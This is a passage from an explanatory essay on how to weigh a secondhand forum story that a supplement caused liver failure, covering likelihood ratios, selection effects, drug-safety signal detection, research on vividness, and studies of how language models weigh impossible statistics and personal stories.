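When a story gets through a relay, the relay's tendency to embellish weakens it as evidence much more than a tendency to omit things. A friend who loves drama might have an r of 0.95 and an s of 0.3, because the friend rarely leaves out a disaster and often adds one. That friend cuts the cousin's ratio from 9 to 2.4. A forgetful friend, who mentions the liver only half the time but almost never makes it up (r = 0.5, s = 0.01), cuts it only to 7.6.

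The formulas assume that a relay's rates depend only on what the relay heard. That would be wrong if the friend read the hospital chart in person, and so was an observer too, or if the friend had been reading alarming threads about the same brand and let them influence the retelling. In the second case, the post partly reflects other posts, and a reader who counts them all will count some evidence twice.

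### Which stories reach the reader

So far we have assumed that the cousin would tell the friend something whatever happened, and that only the content was uncertain. Forums are different because hardly anyone posts that a friend's cousin took a supplement for two weeks and felt fine.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the coin's probable bias could then be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips. If the speaker chose the three flips before tossing, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker always reports three randomly chosen heads when there are at least three, it is 59%.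 If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%.

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal an empty room, and the contestant may switch. Whether switching improves the contestant's chances depends on the rule the host uses to choose a door. Fallis and Lewis complain that many popular explanations of the puzzle give the right answer for a bad reason and fail once the rule changes slightly. They would rather teach people to ask how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

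Selection can be deliberate. Yudkowsky imagines that the owner of a box hires a clever arguer to persuade buyers that it contains a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave some out. *The Bottom Line*, a companion essay, concludes that the arguer's written verdict is evidence only of which owner paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is still some evidence.

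Readers of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* argued about when the discount should apply. One proposed starting from a lower prior as soon as an arguer begins to speak. Another replied that if lightning killed the arguer after the opening sentence, the probability should still be about one half. Yudkowsky thought credence should rise with each good point and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping shows that the arguer had nothing more to add. Likewise, if a law firm has advertised for months for people injured by the supplement and its website describes three cases, the number of cases is more informative than their details.

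In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson asked what filters operate in areas such as medicine, law and teaching. Nobody has a good answer for supplement stories on forums. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome evidence. A reader who dismisses the supplement post because "people only post bad news" should be able to say how many posts a harmless supplement would produce.

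### One post, nine patients and nine copies

The numbers below are invented and give only a rough estimate for the second of the post's three claims, that the supplement causes liver failure. Suppose a million people take it. Liver failure is rarer than the serious injuries in the earlier example, so suppose that 10 of them would suffer it by chance if the supplement is harmless, and 30 in total if it is harmful. If 30% of cases are reported on a forum either way, a harmless supplement produces 3 posts on average and a harmful one produces 9.

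When many people each have a small chance of posting, the number of posts follows a *Poisson distribution*. If the average is m, the probability of no posts is e⁻ᵐ. The probability of at least one post is therefore 1 − e⁻³, or 0.950, if the supplement is harmless, and 1 − e⁻⁹, or 0.9999, if it is harmful. The ratio is about 1.05, so a reader who starts with a credence of 5% that the supplement is harmful should end at about 5.2%. This would hold even if the post were completely accurate, because among a million users, someone would probably have a story like this even if the supplement were harmless.

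The result depends on how the patient was chosen. If a researcher drew one user at random from the million and that user's liver had failed, the ratio would be 30 to 10, or 3. The post is weaker evidence, even if the patient and the illness are the same, because an unlucky patient had many more chances to reach the reader.

Suppose that a complete search finds exactly nine posts about nine different patients. The probability of nine posts is 0.0027 if the supplement is harmless and 0.132 if it is harmful. The ratio is about 49 (3⁹ × e⁻⁶), which raises a 5% credence that the supplement is harmful to 72%. If all nine turn out to be copies of one post, they describe only one case, and for a reader who knows only that at least one case exists, the ratio is back to 1.05. The copies add no evidence, since people copy frightening posts whether or not the supplement is to blame.

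If the search was complete and found only one patient, the ratio is 3 × e⁻⁶, or about 0.007. The story then counts heavily in the supplement's favour, because even a harmless product should have produced about three. In this example, five or fewer patients point towards safety and six or more towards harm. Calculating the ratio requires knowing how many people take the supplement and how many of them post, which no forum reader knows. But the example shows why finding only one case after searching everywhere is different evidence from coming across a case.

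Independence can also mean two things here, either that the witnesses are separate or that the patients are. If the cousin's sister separately saw the hospital chart and is as reliable as the cousin, their two ratios of 9 multiply to 81 and raise the credence that the cousin lost liver function from 5% to 81%. *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) works out such ratios for any number of unreliable sources that agree or conflict. But the sister and the cousin are describing one patient, and even nine witnesses who made that liver failure almost certain would leave the evidence that the supplement caused it about as weak as before. For the causal claim, the posts have to be about separate patients.

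Agreement between posts can also hide disagreement about the reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives who each report that a theft had exactly one culprit, although each suspects a different person. Two posters may both blame the supplement, one because of a herb in every capsule and the other because of a contaminated batch. Each explanation makes the other less necessary, but a reader who sees only that both posters blame the supplement will miss this.

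### When the rates are guesses

The numbers in the last two calculations are all invented, and changing them can change the result a lot. If 3% of patients post instead of 30%, the ratio for "at least one post" rises from 1.05 to 2.3, and the ratio for nine posts about nine patients rises from 49 to almost 11,000. Suppose instead that a television report makes patients taking a harmless supplement three times as likely to post, so that it also produces nine posts on average. If the average for a harmful supplement stays at nine, the ratio for nine posts is exactly 1. Someone who wanted a particular answer could choose a posting rate that gave it, and the calculation would still look rigorous.

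Lawyers have worried for decades about using probability theory to analyse trials. Tribe, whose hearsay triangle appeared earlier, coined the phrase "trial by mathematics" in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), this is still a minority approach among legal scholars.

Doing the sums is still worthwhile because people who skip them also make mistakes. Schum and Martin asked people to judge the same evidence in two ways. When participants gave one overall weight to each piece of testimony, they tended to count a second witness to the same event at full value, and they sometimes treated contradictory testimony as support. When they instead judged each factor separately, such as how likely a witness was to say something if it were false, the ratios that the researchers calculated from their answers usually gave the second witness less weight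 than the first. The study could test whether people were consistent but not whether their numbers were right, because the cases were invented and had no true answer.

For a forum post, the formulas may be most useful for finding out which guess affects the conclusion. One post about a common illness is still weak evidence of cause when the posting rate falls tenfold, because the ratio is only 2.3. But the figure of 49 for nine posts no longer holds once the television report is taken into account. A model that computed both would have reason to check for publicity before treating a cluster of posts as strong evidence.

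### Stories that would be miracles

Hume applied these ideas to miracles in 1748, arguing that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In terms of likelihood ratios, a report makes a claim more likely than not only when its ratio is greater than the odds against the claim. If those odds are a million to one, a report with a ratio of 9 leaves the claim's probability below one in a hundred thousand. Schum and Martin similarly conclude that the rarer the reported event, the more credible its source may have to be.

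Richard Price, a minister who helped publish Thomas Bayes's work on probability, objected in 1767 that people rightly believe very improbable things all the time. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, readers believe it, even though the odds against that number were a million to one and newspapers make mistakes.

The false-alarm rate explains the difference. Suppose the newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time. Its mistakes could be any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so the chance that it would print this one by mistake is about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, more than enough to overcome million-to-one odds. But a friend who lies about holding the winning ticket will always name their own number, so the false reports aren't spread across all the others. If one ticket holder in a thousand would tell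 that lie, the likelihood ratio is at most 1,000, and the chance that the friend has won is about one in a thousand.

People already associate liver damage with herbal capsules, so false or mistaken stories about a supplement will tend to report that harm. A report of a harm that nobody expected, such as a temporary loss of smell, is less likely to be a borrowed rumour. Once other people have read that report, later reports of the same harm lose this advantage because they could be repeating it.

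### Where a single story deserves weight

Single stories are most useful for judging claims that something exists or can happen. If a manufacturer says that nobody has ever suffered liver failure while taking its product, one well-documented case refutes it. The number of healthy users who stayed silent makes no difference, so the selection problem doesn't arise. The model only has to judge whether the story is true, and the retelling formulas are enough for that.

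A single story can also be strong evidence of cause when the harm almost never occurs otherwise. Colloidal silver, which some people take as a supplement, can turn the skin permanently blue-grey. Suppose that a million people take a product, that 20 of them will turn blue if it causes the condition, and that if it doesn't, there is a 1 in 100 probability of even one case by chance. With the same 30% posting rate as before, at least one post has a ratio of about 330, compared with 1.05 for liver failure. But if people also invent posts, at an average of one for every ten such products, the ratio drops to about 10. When chance is such an unlikely explanation, the remaining doubt is nearly all about whether someone made the story up, so checking the source is most useful in these cases.

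Doctors publish *case reports*, detailed accounts of single patients, for similar reasons. A good case report lowers the false-alarm rate by ruling out other causes. It is especially persuasive when the illness went away after the patient stopped taking a drug and returned when they took it again, since a coincidence would have to happen twice.

In December 1961, *The Lancet* published a letter only a few lines long from the obstetrician William McBride, which is one of the best-known early warnings about a drug. McBride reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% of babies generally, and asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing. His figures were rough, but they gave readers a comparison with the usual rate, which an anecdote lacks.

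### Forum posts as drug-safety signals

Drug regulators collect individual reports of suspected side effects because a trial with a few thousand patients will often miss a harm that affects one person in 50,000. They look for *signals*, patterns that justify an investigation, so they can accept evidence far too weak to justify a warning label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a report to have an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a product and an adverse event, but not proof that the drug caused the harm. The supplement post has a product and an event, but it identifies the patient only as somebody's friend's cousin and the reporter only by a username, so it would have trouble qualifying unless the poster answered a message.

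One aim of WEB-RADR, a European research project on social media and drug safety, was to find out whether large numbers of such posts could make up for their individual weakness. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* reports its main test. Researchers took 75 drugs and two lists of known problems, one with 62 changes to FDA labels and the other with 200 validated safety signals. They ran standard statistical methods on Twitter and Facebook posts from 2012 to 2015, and on reports from the same years in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects.

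The social media results were close to guessing. A common measure of such methods is the probability that they rank a real problem above a spurious one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This ranged from 0.47 to 0.53 for Twitter and Facebook, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for VigiBase on the longer list and 0.55 to 0.67 on the shorter one. At best, the posts gave an early alert for 31 of the 200 validated signals, while VigiBase did so for 66. VigiBase also collects individual cases without a count of healthy users, so the lack of a denominator can't fully explain the poor social media results.

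These results are strong evidence against using the tools of the time to search social media for every side effect of every drug. They are weaker evidence about long posts on a specialised health forum. The software had to recognise drugs and symptoms in short, slangy messages, and current language models are much better at that. But interpreting posts more accurately would not reveal who failed to post or which posts were copies. Researchers still disagree about how much social media adds to the existing systems.

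The standard statistical methods make up for the missing denominator by using posts about other products as a baseline. Suppose that 9 of 300 side-effect posts about the supplement mention liver failure (3%), compared with 100 of 20,000 posts about other supplements (0.5%). Liver failure then accounts for six times the share expected from the other supplements. Analysts call this *disproportionality*. It has an advantage over counting posts, because a habit of posting mainly about bad outcomes affects both percentages, but it doesn't protect against a scare about one brand. If a frightening story leads other users of the supplement to blame the capsules for their own liver trouble, the 3% will rise even if the supplement has harmed nobody.

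## Separating vividness from information, in people and in models

The supplement post is easy to picture because the poster mentions yellow eyes and a night in the emergency room. *Vividness* is this concrete, emotional and image-rich quality of a message, as distinct from its information. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes a widely used definition by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, in which vivid information is likely "to attract and hold our attention and to excite the imagination", which false information can do as easily as true information.

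The calculations so far reduced the post to the bare statement "lost liver function". Real posts contain much more, which a model also has to weigh. A detail should raise a model's credence only if it is more likely to appear in a true story than in a false one, and only by as much as that difference justifies.

### When detail counts as evidence

A detail multiplies the post's likelihood ratio by a ratio of its own:

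new ratio = old ratio × P(detail, if the story is true) / P(detail, if the story is false)

The post had a ratio of 3.10 for the narrow claim that the cousin lost liver function, which gave that claim a credence of 14%. The night in the emergency room adds almost nothing. A patient with yellow eyes might well spend a night there whether or not the liver was failing, and anyone inventing the story would think of it too. Suppose the poster also quotes a clotting test from the cousin's discharge letter. The liver makes most of the proteins that clot blood, so doctors use this test to measure how well it is working. If 10% of posters with a true story would quote such a result and only 2% of posters with a false one would, the detail multiplies the ratio by 5, to 15.5, and raises the credence to 45%.

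A checkable detail has some value even before anyone checks it. In experiments on lying, the psychologist Galit Nahari and colleagues found that truthful people included more checkable details than liars, apparently because liars fear being caught. An anonymous poster has less to fear, though, and a chatbot can produce a plausible clotting result in a second. Such details are much more useful once somebody has checked them. The brand and dose in the supplement post hardly make the poster more believable, but they let a reader look for other reports about the same capsules.

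Rich detail in a secondhand story can even be a warning sign. People quickly lose details when they retell a story, as students did in Kovera and colleagues' experiment. If a thirdhand post includes the doctor's exact words and the colour of the hospital blanket, either the poster had a document to copy from or someone in the chain probably filled in missing details.

Each added detail is also one more thing that can be wrong. The probability that the cousin lost liver function while taking two capsules a day cannot be higher than the probability that the cousin lost liver function at all. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate the more detailed statement as more probable, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. A model can avoid it by judging the claims separately. It might find the liver damage fairly credible and the dose doubtful.

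Some details in a story should affect a model's advice without changing its estimate of how likely harm is. A description of what liver failure is like helps a reader see how bad the outcome would be, and a bad enough outcome can justify caution even at a low probability. An assistant that advises someone to stop taking the capsules for this reason has not overrated the story, as long as it doesn't also report a higher probability of harm.

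### What one case does to people who have the statistics

Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing whether people give single cases too much weight. *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) reports that in a 1977 study by Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett, a few brief personal accounts influenced students' course choices far more than average course ratings did. The students may have had a good reason to rely on the accounts, since someone who took a course can explain what was wrong with it, which an average rating doesn't show.

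In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. They told some viewers that the man was typical of prison guards and others that he was highly unusual, which gave the second group less excuse for generalizing from him. Viewers' opinions of guards in general still followed the interview, and being told he was unusual made little difference. Readers make the same mistake if they conclude from the supplement post that liver failure is common among people who take the capsules.

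Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater (2019), in *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, went further by using a story that should have had no effect. Their 431 participants (after exclusions) read about a clinical trial with 1,000 patients in which vitamin B-12 injections were 87.3% effective against chronic headaches. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued after the injection. The trial's total already included Jamie, so the story's likelihood ratio was 1. Yet participants who read it rated the injections as less effective, and were less willing to give them to their own child, than those who saw only the trial result.

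Two follow-up experiments tested ways to reduce the story's effect. Adding a second patient, for whom the injections had worked, did not consistently help. In the last experiment, with 1,539 participants, some people saw a diagram of 100 coloured figures showing how many patients benefited. For those who also read the story, a circle around one figure showed that the story's patient belonged to the trial. The diagram raised ratings overall, but the story lowered effectiveness ratings by about the same amount whether or not people saw the diagram.

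The experiments by Jaramillo and colleagues show a drop where there should have been none. They can't establish the paper's conclusion that the story made people ignore the trial, because no group read about the failed treatment without also seeing the trial result. The drop might have occurred because participants assumed that the researchers had a reason for singling out Jamie, but Betsch and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in their own work and found no evidence that it accounts for the whole effect.

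The study by Betsch and colleagues also most closely resembles a health forum. They told 277 students at the University of Erfurt about an invented disease and its vaccine. The students learned that either 5% or 40% of vaccinated people had an adverse reaction, then read 20 posts from a simulated bulletin board. Either one or eight of the posts described a reaction, and the rest described vaccinations without problems.

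How much the posts mattered depended on the question. When Betsch and colleagues asked for the probability of a reaction as a percentage, the students mostly followed the statistic (a standardised effect of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the posts). The posts had the larger effect (0.43 compared with 0.29) when students rated how risky the vaccination was on a sliding scale without numbers. Felt risk was also a better predictor of students' intention to get vaccinated than their percentage estimates were. Students who had estimated probabilities first relied more on the statistic when they then judged the risk.

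Some of the effect on felt risk may be reasonable, because "risky" covers how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is, and the posts described reactions that the statistic only counted. But every student read at least one such description, so this doesn't easily explain why felt risk differed between those who read one post and those who read eight. An assistant could show the same split by stating a sensible percentage while giving advice that follows the stories, which a test of the percentage alone would miss.

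In a second experiment with 464 people recruited online, Betsch and colleagues varied the number of posts while keeping the proportion of bad reactions the same. 8 alarming posts out of 20 had no more effect than 4 out of 10. People seem to have treated the board as a sample and estimated a rate from it. That would be sensible if the board were a random sample of vaccinated people. On a real forum, where people whose vaccination went smoothly rarely post, the estimate would be much too high.

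### How much vividness adds

These experiments compare people who read a case with people who didn't, or people who read many cases with people who read few. To isolate vividness, researchers have to give two groups the same information and make only one version vivid. Betsch and colleagues cite earlier work that came close, in which stories about vaccine reactions raised perceived risk more when they were highly emotional. They also cite studies in which stories biased people even when they contained only the statement that a reaction had occurred. Emotion therefore seems to strengthen a bias that exists without it.

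In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory research and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". They attributed the mixed results mainly to researchers using "vivid" to mean many different things. Some later experiments supported their doubts. Collins and colleagues found in 1988 that people thought vivid messages were more persuasive, but these messages changed their attitudes no more than plain ones did. In a 1993 experiment by Frey and Eagly, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the colourful material distracted them from the argument.

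Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain message and then measured their attitudes or intentions. On average, vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. A shift of 0.31 means that a random person who got the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who got the plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. After Blondé and Girandola removed outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

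Even these smaller figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the averages behind it, which would remove mostly small effects. Their chart of effect sizes was also lopsided, as it would be if failed studies had gone unpublished. They ruled out a serious problem because a statistical test for this lopsidedness fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), but with so few studies that is weak evidence against one. The experiments also differed a lot. They used 12 ways of making a message vivid, from photographs to testimonials, and testimonials had larger effects on intentions than other methods did.

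*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers on whether anecdotes persuade people more than statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Otherwise statistics were more persuasive. All three conditions apply to someone who asks about a supplement they are already taking. But anecdotes and statistics contain different information, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference in persuasiveness is due to vividness.

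Stories also influence people for longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann found that the influence of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the influence of a story faded by only 32%. At those rates, if a statistic initially moves someone's estimate by 20 points and a story moves it by 10, the next day the statistic's effect is 5.4 points and the story's is 6.8. This fading doesn't affect a model that has both texts in its prompt, but it does affect forums, because people post what they remember.

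In studies of people, a single case often sways judgement when it shouldn't, even if the writing is flat. Making the case vivid usually adds a little, sometimes adds nothing and occasionally makes it less persuasive, so the research supports a narrower conclusion than the common belief that vivid stories overwhelm people's judgement. Freling and colleagues' results suggest the effect may be larger for frightening questions about a person's own health, although Blondé and Girandola found that vividness did more for positive topics than for negative ones. Nearly all of this research measured persuasion, so it doesn't show how much of that persuasion was mistaken.

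### How models respond to technical detail

The most thorough experiment on whether style sways language models used technical detail instead of emotional detail. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials on six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Newer models have since surpassed all six. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own estimate. The chats were about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease.

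The test varied what one source, an analyst, said. In the simplest version, the analyst gave only an estimate. Other versions added a sound description of the method, either alone, with valid statistics, or with impossible statistics. The last two versions used technical jargon that did not fit the task, with or without statistics.

In the retention chats, for example, the analyst reported that a company kept 49% of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts. A valid version gave a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%. The impossible version gave 48.97% to 49.03%, which would require data on millions of accounts. The flaws in the other two topics were harder to see. In the advertising chats, the analyst reported a p-value smaller than the experiment's design could produce, and in the disease chats, a correlation too high for such noisy measurements.

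Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a *source preference index*:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model's answer matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. If the other sources averaged 82%, the analyst said 49% and the model's answer was 62%, the index would be (62 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.61.

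When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average compared with a bare estimate. Unsuitable jargon had little effect, but impossible statistics worked nearly as well as valid ones. Adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. The analyst's total influence was even more similar, with an index in Opus 4.5 of 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones.

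The results differ by topic, which the average doesn't show. In the retention chats, where the flaw is easiest to see, Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 60% of the total influence whether the message described only the method or also included the impossible interval, and 72% when the interval was valid. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed nearly the same pattern. These three models gave the impossible interval almost no credit, although they should arguably have trusted the analyst less because of it. In the other two topics, all six models gave the analyst at least as much influence for impossible statistics as for valid ones.

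Pradhan and Goley also asked the models to review the statistics in the analyst's message by itself. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted how often a model named the actual flaw. The models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Most also caught the impossible correlation, though GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. None caught the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time. The finding that models can detect bad statistics but don't use this ability in a discussion therefore holds for the retention chats and, for most of the models, the disease chats. In the advertising chats, the models mostly lacked the ability.

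The models' written reasoning shows that they can notice a flaw in a source and still rely on it. In the retention chats, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those trials. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 noted that the interval looked unrealistically precise but decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway. It estimated 52% to 55%, when the other sources averaged about 82%.

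To find the cause, Pradhan and Goley trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on the two open models. A probe trained on one topic could tell sound methods from unsuitable jargon in another, scoring 0.83 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Probes for valid and impossible numbers scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the analyst's message stood alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it was in a group chat. The models may not compute whether the numbers are possible while comparing sources, or they may store the result in a form that the probes cannot detect. OLMo's later training improved its response to unsuitable methods from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index, but its response to impossible numbers only from 0.02 to 0.06.

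Telling the models to think critically did almost nothing. Pradhan and Goley then tried a checklist that named the exact problems to look for, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. They intended it as a best case, because a real user would not know the flaw in advance. The table gives the index for cases where the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
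|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because the models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 lost a good deal of trust in valid statistics, which would make their answers worse whenever the analyst was right. But the checklist also widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from at most 0.10 to at least 0.11. GPT-5.4 lost almost no trust in valid statistics. Prompting therefore seems to have produced some discernment, though it was clumsy. A less specific instruction to verify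 each source's statistics helped Opus 4.5 tell the two apart (0.43 for impossible and 0.63 for valid) but made almost no difference for Haiku 4.5 and Qwen.

None of this tests narrative, and a forum post about a cousin's yellow eyes is written in nearly the opposite style to an analyst's report of a confidence interval. The results do suggest that a model might overlook an impossible laboratory value when summarising ten posts, even if it would notice the value when reading one.

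Other research suggests that models respond well to the look of quantitative evidence. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of how open-minded models are, cites a 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics and quotations to a text raised its rank in model-powered search. A preference for more rigorous evidence is sometimes justified. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models were more confident and more accurate with experimental evidence than with observational evidence.

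Models may also react less to a series of cases than to a count of them. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared new evidence stated as a count with evidence written out one observation at a time. For Qwen3-32B, the slope measuring how strongly its estimate responded was 0.45 to 0.51 with a count and 0.22 to 0.27 with separate observations. If the same holds for forum posts, a model could underrate the evidence from nine patients' separate posts but take it seriously in a one-line summary. However, the observations were bare outcomes without any story, so the comparison tested the effect of format, not vividness.

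### Personal stories and named victims

Models do respond when users tell stories about themselves, but it is unclear whether the stories cause the response. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate everyday controversies, such as whether schools should require community service, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the opposite side. After at least ten minutes, the standard chatbot's position had moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale. The people debating it had moved by 0.87 points, hardly more than the 0.75 points in a comparison group who only read a statement.

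Messages with a personal story preceded a change in the model's stance 40% of the time, compared with 40% for emotional appeals and 41% for logical arguments. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that exchanges with personal stories were the most likely to change the model's stance. Participants also chose what to write, and another model, GPT-4.1, labelled their messages, with only moderate agreement with a human reviewer (73.3%). The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o gave way to users who argued with it, but not that stories worked better than arguments. A user's own story is also firsthand, and an assistant may agree with it to please the user, which is not a reason to agree with a stranger's post.

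Experiments on the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to help one specific, described victim more than a group whose equal hardship is presented in statistics, vary narrative more directly. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tests language models for this effect and reports that alignment training and reasoning amplify it. But deciding whom to help is different from deciding what is true. A model could give more money to a named child than to a thousand anonymous ones and still correctly state how many children are ill.

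*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news articles, tests whether models can spot such a story, not whether the story sways them. Under its guidelines, a personal story alongside statistical context does not trigger the bias. Jaramillo and colleagues' results suggest that this exemption is too broad, since Jamie's story lowered participants' ratings even though they could see the trial result.

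Models can also react less than people do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), emphasising a person's agony changed people's moral judgments about assisted death, but not those of most models. The paper suggests that strict safety training overrides the emotional cue. If so, a model's lack of reaction to a vivid description might reflect a rule about the topic and reveal little about how the model weighs evidence. The same model could still respond to a description of agony in a question about supplements.

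No published experiment seems to have isolated how vividness alone affects a model's credence in a claim like the one in the supplement post. Such an experiment would compare the model's credence across two versions of the same secondhand story, with the same facts but different degrees of vividness. These pairs are hard to write because vivid details often carry information. Removing the night in the emergency room makes the post less vivid, but it also removes a hint about how ill the cousin was. Until someone runs this test, nobody can say with confidence whether current models give vivid forum stories too much weight or too little.

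### What models keep when they retell a story

A model that summarises a forum post adds another retelling, so the kinds of detail it tends to keep matter too. Psychologists study this tendency in people using *transmission chains*, in which one person reads a text and retells it, the next retells that version, and so on. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran such chains with an early version of ChatGPT, using material from earlier experiments on people. Like the people in those experiments, the model tended to preserve negative, threatening and social content better than other content. It also favoured details that fitted gender stereotypes.

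Those results come from a model that is long out of date, and later work suggests that the instructions also matter. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues passed texts repeatedly through several newer models. The texts drifted further towards the models' own tendencies when the instructions were open-ended, such as to take inspiration from a text, than when the models were told to rephrase it.

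*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people's essays argued more from personal experience, while models used more statistical and logical arguments but also increased the amount of emotional language. The study didn't look at retold stories, but this combination would be bad for a forum post. A model might leave out the person who had the experience, as Reddit Answers tends to do, but keep the post's alarming tone.

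Suppose an assistant summarizes the supplement post as "this supplement can cause sudden and devastating liver failure". The summary is less vivid than the post because it omits the yellow eyes and the emergency room. But it is more misleading, because it also omits that the story was about a friend's cousin.

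## Checking the claim and wording the answer

The person asking about the supplement needs an answer, so the assistant has to decide what to look up and how much of the cousin's story to pass on. It can work in this order:

1. Extract the claims. The supplement post contains three, about the event, its cause and how common it is.
2. Mark the ones that someone could check. The event is recorded only in a private medical file, but toxicologists can study the cause and regulators can count cases.
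3. Look for independent evidence on those, meaning evidence that doesn't trace back to the post.
4. Grade the source of whatever is still unsettled.
5. Omit the story, attribute it to the person who told it, or assert what it claims.

A model should check the evidence before the source because good evidence can make the source irrelevant. If a regulator has recalled the capsules over confirmed liver injuries, the poster's honesty no longer matters. LiverTox, a free database from the US National Institutes of Health, is a good place to start for this question. It grades drugs and supplements from A (a well-established cause of liver injury) to E (an unlikely one), with a separate X for products that doctors know too little about.

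Automated fact-checking systems work in a similar order. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) describes a typical system that detects claims worth checking, retrieves and ranks evidence, works out whether each piece supports or opposes the claim, and then gives a verdict. These systems often omit step 4. Schlichtkrull (2024) points out in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* that researchers usually give them a single source, such as Wikipedia, and assume it is trustworthy.

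### Claims that nobody can look up

*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, sorted sentences into seven types so that software could learn to pick out checkable claims. The claim about the cousin would fit the type called "personal experience", which covers claims that nobody can check from public information, such as "I can't save for a deposit." Eighty volunteers labelled sentences from British political television. Of the 4,080 sentences on which most of them agreed, 3.0% were of this type.

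The software doesn't count these sentences as claims. The system in *Real-time Claim Detection from News Articles and Retrieval of Semantically-Similar Factchecks* (2019) is also designed to remove claims based on personal experience or anecdotes, because they are hard to verify.

Full Fact's filter makes sense for a charity with few staff and many politicians to check, but an assistant that copied it could throw away a checkable claim along with the story. In Full Fact's scheme, "my friend's cousin took it and lost liver function" is probably personal experience, "it wrecks your liver" is a claim about causation, and "one in ten users gets ill" is a claim about quantity. But each sentence gets only one label, and posters often leave the causal claim unstated. The assistant should write out the implied claim ("this supplement can damage the liver") as a separate sentence and check it, even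 if it can't verify the story about the cousin.

### Unverifiable and false

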